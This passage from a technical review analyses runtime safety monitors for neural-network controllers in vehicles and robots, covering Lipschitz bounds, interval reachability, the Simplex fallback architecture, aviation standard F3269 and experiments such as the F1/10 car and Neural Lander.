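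Under the timing rule of Henzinger and colleagues, a 4-second horizon leaves 3.8 seconds for the fallback, and a 20-second horizon leaves 19.8. With the 16-layer function, the 4-second horizon produced warnings in 5 runs and the 20-second horizon in 181. Many of the extra warnings may concern states that the satellite would never have entered, because the cone includes every permitted thrust, even those the controller would never command. But the 4-second horizon is too short if the satellite needs ten seconds to stop.

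Henzinger and colleagues report no runs in which a fallback controller takes over, so the experiment doesn't show whether the warnings came early enough. They acknowledge that a fallback may be too late if the satellite is close to the edge of the certified region.

The check times fit easily into a period of 100 milliseconds, but they are averages. Checks are probably slowest near the boundary, where a delay matters most, because the cone overlaps more cubes there. Each cube has one candidate neighbour per neuron, which means 16 in the smallest network and 256 in the largest. At 100 Hz the control period would be 10 milliseconds, shorter than the slowest average in the study, 10.4 milliseconds. For slow checks, Henzinger and colleagues suggest starting each one on a separate processor thread and looking further ahead to make up for the delay.

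It is also unclear how much a pass proves about the controller. The barrier condition depends on the controller's command, but the monitor has only the limits on that command. Suppose the plant in the one-dimensional example moves at a rate x′ = 0.5x + u, with u between −1 and 1. At x = 1 the condition requires u to be at most −0.5. Some permitted commands satisfy this, so B is a valid barrier function for a suitable controller. However, a controller that always outputs zero would let x leave the safe set. Henzinger and colleagues don't explain how their program evaluates the condition without the controller. If the program only establishes that a safe thrust exists, a second check has to confirm that the controller outputs one.

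### A narrower cone

A monitor with access to the network that steers the vehicle could discard many of the states in the cone. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) gives a method that could do this. It starts with a box of possible states and uses a verification tool called CROWN to find two linear functions that bound the network's output from below and above throughout the box. Combining these functions with the plant's equations gives a rule for how the lower and upper corners of the box move. Simulating the two corners once then produces a box that contains every reachable state at each moment.

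The linear functions keep the direction of the network's response, which a Lipschitz bound discards. In the earlier reachable-set example, the network outputs −2x and steadies a plant that would otherwise drift from its target. The box then shrinks in the tighter versions of the method, whereas a Lipschitz ball has to grow.

The method takes more computation than a Lipschitz bound. According to Jafarpour and colleagues, one run of CROWN on k layers of N neurons takes on the order of k²N³ operations. For three layers of 64 neurons this is about 2.4 million, three times the figure for ECLipsE-Fast. CROWN has to run at least once per simulation step, so predicting one second in 100 steps takes at least 240 million operations. The tightest version runs CROWN once per state variable in every step, so a plant with six variables requires six times as many operations. Splitting the first box into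 smaller ones improves the result but multiplies the computation again.

For a network that learns during operation, interval reachability has an important advantage over a stored certificate because each prediction uses the current weights. A weight update therefore doesn't invalidate anything the next prediction needs. The program only has to finish each prediction before the vehicle reaches the predicted states.

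### Repairing the network after a warning

A warning also identifies a region where the barrier function is wrong, which is useful for retraining. Henzinger and colleagues describe earlier work on a learner-monitor loop, in which the monitor collects violations during operation and adds them to the training data. They suggest that their own monitor could supply such violations during operation or testing.

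Retraining on a list of violations may fix those cases without fixing others nearby, and it may create new violations elsewhere. A satellite that adopted retrained weights in flight would therefore still need the monitor or a new offline proof.

### Reusing earlier verification results

Consecutive checks are usually similar, because a vehicle moves only a short distance in one control period and a learning step changes the weights only slightly. Wei and Liu use this similarity to speed up the verification of open-loop properties, which require that every input in a set X produces an output in a set Y. An online check only has to cover the current input set and the current version of the network, while an offline proof would have to cover all those that might occur.

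Their basic method propagates intervals through the network and cuts the input set into pieces when the result is too wide. In one example, the inputs lie between −5 and 3 and the permitted outputs between −2 and 12. Interval propagation gives an output range of 0 to 13, which exceeds the upper limit. Cutting the inputs at −1 gives two output ranges, 2 to 10 and 0 to 5, both within the limits. In their experiments, computing output ranges for all the pieces took up to 99.4 per cent of the time.

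The first way to save time, which Wei and Liu call branch management, is to keep the old cuts. If the inputs now extend from −6 to 3, the piece from −1 to 3 is unchanged, and the program recomputes only the other piece. It makes new cuts only when the old ones start to give much wider ranges.

Perturbation tolerance goes further and skips a piece that has changed, provided the earlier proof left enough margin. This is where the Lipschitz bound helps. Suppose the network has L = 2 and the inputs from −5 to −1 gave outputs from 2 to 10. Extending that piece to −6 adds inputs at most 1 away from the old ones, so the new outputs lie between 0 and 12 and still pass. In general, if an output must not exceed d and its verified maximum is m, the old proof holds until the inputs have moved by

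(d − m)/L.

Halving L doubles how long each proof stays valid. Wei and Liu compute L once before deployment with a semidefinite program, since the weights are frozen in this case.

Replacing each weight with a small interval gives the same kind of tolerance to weight changes. A proof for this interval network covers every network whose weights lie inside the intervals, so it remains valid until a weight leaves its interval. With wider intervals, the proof stays valid longer, but the output ranges are looser.

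Incremental computation stores the ranges of the hidden neurons. If an update changes only the last layer, the program reuses these ranges and recomputes just that layer.

In their main experiment, Wei and Liu used a network that predicts a person's next three velocities from the last three. The network has four layers, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer. They split the inputs into 250 pieces and, over 100 consecutive time steps, verified a property that limits the predicted velocities and accelerations.

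| What changes | Method | Average time | Share of inputs verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input set | Start afresh | 11.23 s | 99.93% |
| Input set | Keep the cuts | 2.44 s | 100% |
| Input set | Keep the cuts, use the Lipschitz bound | 1.44 s | 100% |
| All weights | Start afresh | 11.55 s | 93.70% |
| All weights | Keep the cuts, use weight intervals | 0.43 s | 93.14% |
| Last layer | Start afresh | 11.40 s | 94.38% |
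| Last layer | Keep the cuts, use weight intervals and stored ranges | 0.12 s | 93.67% |

The reported gain of up to 100 times comes from the last case, where the exact ratio is 94. Adding the Lipschitz bound saved 41 per cent of the remaining time when the input set changed, without reducing the share of inputs verified. An alternative that verifies a slightly enlarged input set in advance was a little faster, at 1.33 seconds, but verified only 97.06 per cent of the inputs.

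The property has to hold for every input, and Wei and Liu want the program to stop and repair the network if it can't verify this. In the experiments with changing weights, about 6 per cent of the inputs remained unverified even when the program started from scratch, so under that rule it would often have stopped the network. Reusing earlier results made the check faster but could not resolve these inputs.

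The network in the experiment also predicts motion without controlling a plant, so a wrong verdict had no effect on later inputs. The fastest average time, 0.12 seconds, would span 12 control periods at 100 Hz, and it applies only to updates of the last layer. Wei and Liu propose verifying the enlarged sets and interval networks in the background while an earlier proof still holds. This works if each proof remains valid until the next one is ready.

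A second experiment used an image that gradually gets darker. The classifier was supposed to give the same answer for all small changes to the image, but it didn't. The Lipschitz bound therefore couldn't help, because it only extends a margin that the program has already proven. Keeping the cuts reduced the time from 64 to 37 seconds.

Faster Lipschitz algorithms might now also help when the weights change. On a network of about this size, ECLipsE-Fast took a small fraction of the 0.43 seconds in the table. After computing a new bound, the program could check each of the 250 pieces by running the updated network once at the piece's centre, as in the earlier map of cells. Each piece has nine dimensions, so the margins may be too wide for some networks.

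### A Lipschitz filter with estimated constants

Kostelac and colleagues simulate a wing with five state variables: its vertical displacement and pitch, their rates of change, and the angle of a flap. The learned part of the controller is a table of commands for many combinations of state and disturbance, so the Lipschitz constants in this study describe the plant rather than a network.

As described earlier, the filter compares the wing's next state with a stored one that the designers know to be safe. In operation it treats each state variable separately. For variable i, it allows for a deviation of

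δᵢ = (1 + T Lᵢ)|xᵢ − x̄ᵢ| + T L_u‖u − ū‖,

where x̄ and ū are the stored state and command, T is the control period of 1 millisecond, and Lᵢ and L_u are local Lipschitz constants of the wing's equations of motion. The command passes if every δᵢ is at most the distance from the stored next state to the limit for that variable. This has to hold for each of the stored states from which the program calculated the command.

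The local constants are the estimates mentioned earlier, obtained from tiny nudges to the state, not proven bounds. Kostelac and colleagues write that this makes the filter conservative, but a slope measured at one point can easily be too low for a larger distance. For example, a spring that stiffens as it stretches could have a force of x + 100x³. A tiny nudge at x = 0 gives a slope of 1, but the average slope between 0 and 0.1 is 2. The wing also has nonlinear stiffness, so the same error can occur there.

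A proven local bound would avoid this error. The slope of the spring's force is 1 + 300x², which is at most 4 for any x between 0 and 0.1, so 4 is a valid Lipschitz constant on that interval. Finding such bounds for the wing would take more work, but the designers have its equations and could do it before deployment.

Even exact constants would not make the separate checks sound, because the formula for each variable leaves out the influence of the other state variables. Suppose the wing's state and command match a stored case, except that the wing is moving upwards 0.03 metres per second faster. One millisecond later, the wing is 0.03 millimetres higher than in the stored case, but the formula gives a displacement deviation of zero. If the stored next state is 0.01 millimetres below the limit, the filter approves a command that takes the wing past the limit. The first inequality that Kostelac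 and colleagues prove does not have this fault, because it uses the distance between complete states.

The inequality must also account for delay, because the flap responds 8 milliseconds, or eight control periods, after a command. For known delays, Kostelac and colleagues suggest replacing T in the inequality with the total delay and scaling the constants, but they give no scaling factor. With a constant of 50 per second, replacing T alone gives a growth factor of 1 + 0.008 × 50 = 1.4. Over eight separate steps, the deviation can grow by a factor of 1.05⁸, or about 1.48, so the adjusted inequality would still underestimate the possible deviation.

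When a check fails, the controller can apply a conservative default command or retrain on the current state. Retraining would have to finish within a millisecond to help with the next command, and Kostelac and colleagues acknowledge that it takes extra computation. They expect checks to fail very rarely because the stored states cover the operating range densely.

They tested the complete controller in 1,000 simulated runs of 10 seconds, with turbulence for half of each run. Its largest vertical displacement averaged 6.9 millimetres, compared with 8.0 for the optimiser alone and 8.1 for reinforcement learning alone. This is a good result for the controller but provides little evidence about the filter. The runs contained ten million control periods at 1,000 commands a second, but the paper doesn't report how many checks failed, how long a check took, or how the controller performed without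 the filter.

### Learning inside the loop

Lippi studies a simplified exoskeleton joint whose angle x follows

x⁺ = 1.05x + 0.15x³ + u + noise.

Mechanical stops keep the angle between −5 and 5 radians. A conventional controller pushes the joint towards a moving target, and a network with eight tanh neurons adds a correction. Lippi first trained the network offline on 150 samples of small movements, in which the target never exceeded 0.3 radians. The cubic term is 0.15 at 1 radian but only 0.004 at 0.3 radians, so the data contain almost no trace of it.

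When the target then made larger movements and the network stayed frozen, the simulation diverged in 64 of 100 runs. The network had changed which states the joint visited, and it had no training data for the new ones. The paper's remedy is to keep updating the weights in every control period.

These updates can also destabilise the loop. Lippi proves that, under certain conditions, learning converges if the learning rate is below 2/L_θ, where L_θ is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient of the training loss. This constant limits how fast the gradient can change as the weights change. Lippi considers it intractable to compute during operation or to bound for this plant, and instead clips the gradient, shortening it whenever its length exceeds 0.5.

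With clipping, the mean squared tracking error was 0.0044, compared with 0.2037 for the conventional controller alone. Without clipping, and with a learning rate of 0.5, it was 19.31. That is a typical error of about 4.4 radians, compared with 0.07 with clipping, so the joint was probably swinging between its stops. With a learning rate of 0.01, the network learned too slowly and gave an error of 0.71, worse than the conventional controller alone.

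The comparison does not isolate the effect of clipping, because the paper gives no learning rate for the successful run. The large error may come from the missing clipping, a higher rate, or both. The averages also cover only the 36 runs in which the frozen network remained stable, so they don't show how well learning works in the other 64. A classical adaptive controller without a neural network came close, with an error of 0.0062, and that kind of controller has a stability proof.

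Lippi calls clipping an empirical heuristic, and it cannot replace the condition on the learning rate. For example, suppose the loss is 5θ² for a single weight θ. Its gradient is 10θ, so L_θ is 10 and the learning rate must be below 0.2. With a rate of 0.5 and no clipping, every update multiplies the weight by −4. Clipping the gradient at 0.5 limits each step to 0.25 and so limits the size of the oscillation, but a weight that starts at 0.01 still ends up alternating between 0.16 and −0.09 forever.

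The intractable constant L_θ also differs from the network's Lipschitz constant with respect to its inputs. For a network that outputs θx and learns from the loss ½(θx − y)², the input constant is |θ|, while L_θ is x². When the angle x is 0.3 radians, the learning rate can be as high as 22, but at 5 radians it must be below 0.08, whatever the value of θ. Lippi suggests limiting the spectral norms of the weights before deployment so that L_θ has a known maximum. That would not be enough in this example, because L_θ depends only on x.

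Bounding the network's input constant, by contrast, is easy for eight neurons, and a program could do it after every update. The contraction test then shows how useful the bound would be. The conventional controller responds to the error with a gain of 0.6. Leaving out its smaller term for the rate of change, the joint follows

x⁺ = 0.45x + 0.15x³ − g(x) + 0.6 × target,

where g is the network's correction. No global test can succeed, because the slope of the cubic term grows without limit. For angles between −1 and 1, the slope without the network is at most 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.9, so the loop contracts if the network's Lipschitz constant is below 0.1 and the joint stays in this range.

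But that test would reject a network that learned the ideal correction, g(x) = 0.15x³, which cancels the cubic term and leaves a slope of 0.45 everywhere. The slope of g itself reaches 0.45 at 1 radian, more than four times the test's limit. The solution is again to bound the slope of the whole difference 0.15x³ − g(x), for which the limit is 0.55.

This requires the engineer to know the cubic term at least approximately, although the network was supposed to learn it. If the coefficient lies between 0.1 and 0.2, the uncertainty adds at most 0.15 to the slope, which lowers the limit on the difference from 0.55 to 0.4.

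## Tests on physical vehicles

A physical vehicle departs from its simulation model because its tyres slip and its motors respond late. Engineers who let an untrusted network drive a physical vehicle often add a second controller that can take over. Tests of this setup mainly check whether the second controller takes over in time.

### The Simplex architecture

Tests on physical vehicles usually use the Simplex architecture. A monitor checks the vehicle's state, the proposed command, or both, and a switching rule determines whether the untrusted controller or the simpler, trusted fallback drives.

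The Simplex architecture predates the current interest in neural networks. According to Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, it was originally meant for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and updating controllers while a system runs. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains that the untrusted controller needs no guarantees and that the fallback may sacrifice performance for safety. A second copy of the network would make a poor fallback because it would share the first one's faults. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes this point about redundant learned components in general, and applies the architecture to perception instead of control.

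The aim is to let the network drive for as long as the fallback could still recover. Suppose a car drives straight at a wall at 1.5 metres per second, receives 20 commands a second, and has a fallback that brakes at 3 metres per second squared. The car needs 37.5 centimetres to stop and travels 7.5 centimetres between commands. At 42 centimetres from the wall, the fallback can still stop it. By the next command, the car is 34.5 centimetres away and will hit the wall even if the fallback brakes at once.

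The monitor therefore has to predict the next state and approve a command only if the fallback could recover from that state. If the car starts in a recoverable state and every approved command leads to another one, the fallback can take over at any time. If no approval arrives before the command is due, the fallback takes over from a state that the previous check showed to be recoverable. Waiting longer would break this argument, because the car would keep moving under an unapproved command, so a late approval counts as a failed check.

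### The F1/10 racing car

Musau and colleagues used this architecture on their one-tenth-scale car. The monitor predicts the car's motion with the equations

x′ = v cos θ,  y′ = v sin θ,  θ′ = (v/0.45) tan δ,

v′ = −c_a v + c_a c_m(u − c_h),

where x and y give the position, θ is the heading, v the speed, δ the steering angle and u the throttle. The 0.45 is the distance between the axles in metres. Musau and colleagues fitted the other three constants to recorded drives, once for the simulator and once for the physical car. For the physical car, c_a is 2.98, c_m is 0.0037 and c_h is −222.

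The model fit closely, with a validation mean squared error of 0.000675, but its constants look odd. The paper uses the same symbol for the throttle and the chosen speed. If the two are equal, the model predicts that the physical car settles at about 0.82 metres per second whether the chosen speed is 0.5 or 1. But the throttle may be in different units.

The experiments used three untrusted controllers, one at a time. Pure pursuit follows the centre line and ignores obstacles. The disparity extender, which won an F1/10 competition in 2019, steers towards the largest gap around the car. The third is a convolutional network that steers from camera images. Musau and colleagues trained it to imitate a path-following controller on a track without obstacles. The fallback controller is a disparity extender that drives at no more than 0.3 metres per second and stops if an obstacle comes within half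 a metre.

The monitor predicts the car's motion over the next second and refines the prediction until its 25 milliseconds run out. It assumes that the proposed command stays fixed and that the other cars keep their speed and direction. It draws a box around the positions the car could reach during each time step, which is at first 0.1 seconds long. If a box overlaps a wall, a cone or another car's predicted position, the command fails the check. Later rounds use shorter steps, which give smaller boxes and fewer false alarms. After a switch, the untrusted controller must propose safe commands for 30 periods in a row, or 1.5 seconds, before it may drive again.

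This monitor checks a command the network has already produced, so it needs no Lipschitz bound on the network, and the network's size and type don't matter. However, the prediction covers only one fixed command, while the network will issue 20 in that second.

Such a prediction could still guarantee safety with a suitable fallback. In the car's model, the shape of the path depends on the steering angle but not on the speed. A car that brakes without changing its steering angle therefore stays on the path the monitor has checked, and it can't hit a fixed obstacle if it stops before the end of that path. Musau and colleagues chose the one-second horizon partly because of how long the car took to stop. But their fallback steers towards gaps, and the check doesn't cover the path the car then takes.

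They counted collisions in simulated one-minute races at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres per second, with and without fixed obstacles, and with two or three opponents. There were five races for each combination, so each controller drove 60 races alone and 60 with the monitor and fallback. The number of races with a collision was:

| Untrusted controller | Alone | With monitor and fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Pure pursuit | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
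| Camera network | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Disparity extender | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

The architecture clearly helped the first two controllers. Musau and colleagues write that collisions also fell for the disparity extender, but their figures show a rise. With the fallback, this controller had ten collisions, all at 0.5 metres per second against two opponents. In that setting, the car crashed in every race with the fallback and in none without it. Musau and colleagues don't explain this.

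The remaining collisions were possible because nobody had verified the fallback controller. Musau and colleagues eliminated them in later simulations by predicting much further ahead, but the fallback then drove far more of the time.

An uncertain model of the car also makes the fallback drive more often. In separate simulations with the camera network, the fallback drove 20 per cent of the time when the monitor used exact values for the car's constants and position. Allowing the constants to be wrong by up to 25 per cent raised this to 44 per cent. With an error of up to 45 per cent and a position estimated from the car's sensors, the fallback drove 98 per cent of the time. Reducing the error in the car's model would let the network drive more, but a tighter bound on the network would make no difference in these simulations.

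The tests on the physical car produced the timings reported earlier and demonstrations with two cars, but no collision counts. The track was unusually favourable for timing because it was barely 2 metres across at its widest. Many commands therefore failed the check, and failed checks finish sooner because each round of the calculation ends as soon as it finds an overlap. On the wider simulated track, using a laptop, the average check at 1 metre per second took 14.86 milliseconds, compared with 9.36 on the physical car, and 2.83 per cent of checks were late. The program finishes any round it has started, even after the deadline, so it does not treat a late answer as a failure.

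Musau and colleagues would also like to predict the network's later commands, but they consider it unclear how to generate realistic camera images for the predicted states. A Lipschitz bound could limit how far those commands differ from the present one, but only with a limit on how much the camera image changes as the car moves.

### A pendulum with a two-millisecond monitor

Nesti and colleagues tested a monitor that does far less arithmetic. Their plant is a Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to the end of a motorised horizontal arm, which falls over unless the arm keeps moving to balance it. A network with 128 hidden neurons chooses the motor's voltage every 4 milliseconds. The monitor runs every 2 milliseconds and calculates

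xᵀPx,

where x contains the angles and speeds of the pole and arm, measured from the balanced position. Before deployment, an optimiser chose the matrix P so that the fallback should be able to recover from any state where this number is below 1. When the number reaches 1, the fallback takes over, and the network resumes once it has dropped below 0.1. The gap between the two thresholds prevents rapid switching back and forth.

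The longest recorded calculation of this number took 0.38 microseconds. Sending the network the state, running it and returning its command took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds in 10,000 samples. In the slowest case, only 24 microseconds of the control period remained, so a check that had to wait for the command would have had almost no time.

The network runs under ordinary Linux, while the monitor and fallback run under a real-time operating system in an isolated part of the same chip. The monitor also checks whether a new command has arrived from the Linux side, so it can detect a missed deadline as well as a dangerous state. In one run Nesti and colleagues present, someone pushed the pendulum, the network drove it towards instability, and the fallback brought it back before the network resumed control.

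The region where xᵀPx is below 1 depends on the plant and the fallback but not on the network, so an engineer could retrain the network on the running pendulum without computing a new certificate. Nesti and colleagues list such fine-tuning among the benefits of the design. If a bad update makes the network useless, the fallback controls the pendulum most of the time.

The monitor checks only the current state. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing stability requires predicting one step ahead, which they left out because timing was tight. They argue that the region is much smaller than the true set of recoverable states, and report that the problem never occurred in extensive experiments. They also found no unrecoverable states when they sampled the region's edge in simulation and varied the model's constants by 5 per cent, though sampling can miss some.

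A fixed margin could replace the missing prediction. Suppose xᵀPx can rise by at most 0.05 before a switch takes effect, whatever voltage the network outputs. If the monitor switches at 0.95 instead of 1, the pendulum is still inside the region when the fallback takes over. An engineer could calculate this margin in advance from the motor's voltage limit, again without a Lipschitz bound on the network.

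Nesti and colleagues also built the architecture into a physical rover that drives along a corridor. Its monitor uses safety zones based on measured distances to obstacles, because the unsafe situations are harder to describe with equations. They report that on both machines the fallback helped prevent faults caused by the learned controller.

### Safe regions assembled during the drive

If the certified region is much smaller than the true set of recoverable states, the monitor switches to the fallback earlier than necessary. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) enlarge the region for a wheeled robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. The fallback is a form of pure pursuit, and the states it can recover from depend on how sharply the path bends.

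Before deployment, their program divides the possible curvatures into narrow ranges and, for each range, divides the robot's position and heading errors into cells. For each cell, it tries to prove that the fallback returns the robot to a small stable region around the path without exceeding the 1-metre limit. If the proof fails, the program splits the cell and tries again. This took about 100 minutes on a laptop for one set of fallback settings.

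During the drive, the monitor estimates which curvatures the robot may meet while it recovers, and keeps only the states that are safe for all of them. On a left-hand bend, for example, it can keep states that would be unsafe on a sharp right-hand bend. It then predicts where the proposed command would take the robot and approves the command if that state is one it kept. Over 81,749 decisions on the physical robot, this took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most, which is under a tenth of the 50-millisecond control period.

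In simulations that used the same equations as the proof, predicting one control period ahead was enough. The robot stayed within 1 metre of its path in all 4,000 runs, although an injected fault reversed the untrusted controller's turning commands. Jäger and colleagues then drove the physical robot around circular paths of three curvatures, again with injected faults. They tried two versions of the fallback separately and then together. The combined results were:

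| How far ahead the monitor predicts | Takeovers by the fallback | Breaches of the 1-metre limit | Largest distance from the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.50 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

With one-step prediction, which never failed in the matched simulation, the physical robot strayed more than 11 metres. The proof's equations leave out wheel slip, motor delay and limits on acceleration. Predicting further ahead compensates for these omissions by making the fallback take over earlier, but Jäger and colleagues had to find out by experiment how far ahead to predict. The physical robot's safety therefore depends partly on test results. A Lipschitz bound on the untrusted controller would not have revealed the error in the plant model.

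Finally, a neural network trained on recorded human driving drove the robot on an urban test track, with the monitor predicting 0.6 seconds ahead. In three runs, the robot never strayed more than 0.41 metres from its path. Excluding takeovers caused by jumps in the path at the start and end, the fallback took over about once per run and never for longer than 1.05 seconds. This suggests that the network could do most of the driving, although three runs are too few to estimate how often the system would fail.

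### The aviation standard

The standards organisation ASTM has a standard for this kind of architecture in aircraft, F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It offers runtime assurance as an alternative to proving a complex function safe at design time. The function may be a neural network or commercial software whose source code is unavailable.

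The assurance comes from the components around that function: an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function. A safety assessment of the aircraft determines the level of design assurance each component must meet. Designers must derive requirements for these components from the standard, include them in the larger system's specification, and then verify and validate them. F3269 also covers how to determine the safe boundaries, and its appendices include an example of a timing and latency requirement and another on neural adaptive flight control.

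The previous edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), covered only unmanned aircraft. The 2021 edition still focuses on them but may apply to some functions of crewed aircraft and ground systems. It is also intended to let designers upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval, which would suit a neural network whose weights are updated.

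The F1/10 car's unverified fallback would be hard to reconcile with these rules. The rules would also apply to a program that computes Lipschitz bounds if the monitor used those bounds to approve commands, because the program would then be part of the safety monitor. Its code would need assurance even if the formula it evaluates had been proved.

### Neural Lander

A Lipschitz bound played a direct part in the test flights in *Neural Lander* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2018). Close to the ground, a drone's own airflow gives it extra lift, so a controller that ignores this ground effect struggles to land precisely. Shi and colleagues trained a network to predict the extra force from the drone's height, velocity, orientation and rotor commands. A conventional feedback controller flies the drone and subtracts the predicted force from the force it requests from the rotors.

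The training data came from a single flight of just under six minutes by an expert pilot. During training, spectral normalisation kept the network's Lipschitz constant within a chosen bound, L_a. This method rescales the weight matrices, much like the projection described earlier.

The bound first helps with a circular calculation. The predicted force depends on the rotor commands, but the controller needs the prediction to choose those commands. The drone therefore uses its previous commands in the prediction. With the state held fixed, repeating this calculation converges to the correct commands if

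‖B₀⁻¹‖L_a < 1,

where the matrix B₀ converts rotor commands into thrust and torque. This is a contraction test like the earlier one, applied to a calculation instead of a moving plant.

The stability proof also has to allow for the outdated commands in the prediction. Let s combine the drone's position and velocity errors, and suppose that the commands change by at most ρ‖s‖ from one step to the next. The predicted force is then wrong by at most L_aρ‖s‖ because of the delay. If the smallest feedback gain k satisfies k > L_aρ, the feedback outweighs this error, and ‖s‖ shrinks towards a limit of at most

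ε/(k − L_aρ),

where ε is the network's largest error in predicting the force. With the invented values k = 5, ρ = 0.5 and ε = 0.4, the limit is 0.1 for L_a = 2 and 0.4 for L_a = 8. For L_a = 10 the proof fails.

Shi and colleagues assume that ε is bounded, and the Lipschitz bound alone doesn't make it small. The assumption about ρ is also too strict for a drone that follows a curve, because its commands have to change even when its tracking error is zero. The argument holds if the commands can change by up to an extra c in each step, but the limit then rises to (ε + L_a c)/(k − L_aρ). With c = 0.1 and L_a = 2, it rises from 0.1 to 0.15.

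The flights compared the same feedback controller with and without the learned force. Adding the force reduced the drone's height error at the end of a landing from 13 centimetres to zero, and reduced sideways drift by as much as 90 per cent. In another test, the drone followed an ellipse that passed over the edge of a table, where the ground effect changes abruptly. A network trained for that space reduced the height error from 15.3 centimetres to 2.7.

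Shi and colleagues also report that a network trained without spectral normalisation could cause a crash. This is good evidence for limiting the network's slope during training, but weaker evidence for the stability conditions. The paper gives no values for the two sides of either inequality, so the flights don't show how close the drone came to violating them.

The drone did not compute a Lipschitz bound in flight, because training had already fixed the weights and their bound. *Neural-Swarm2* (2020) uses the same normalisation to train networks that predict the forces between neighbouring drones. The network weights on the F1/10 car, the pendulum and the path-following robot also stayed fixed during the reported runs, so none of these tests required a new certificate before the next command.

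Neural Lander would suit such a test if its network kept learning in flight. Its position controller runs at about 10 Hz, or once every 100 milliseconds. After each update, the drone could compute a new bound and adopt the weights only if k > L_aρ and ‖B₀⁻¹‖L_a < 1 still held. Normalising the weights again would also work but, like the earlier projection, could weaken the network unnecessarily. The flights would have to establish whether the drone's own processor can compute the bound on time while also flying the drone. They would also have to check the force prediction separately, because an update can satisfy both conditions and still increase ε.
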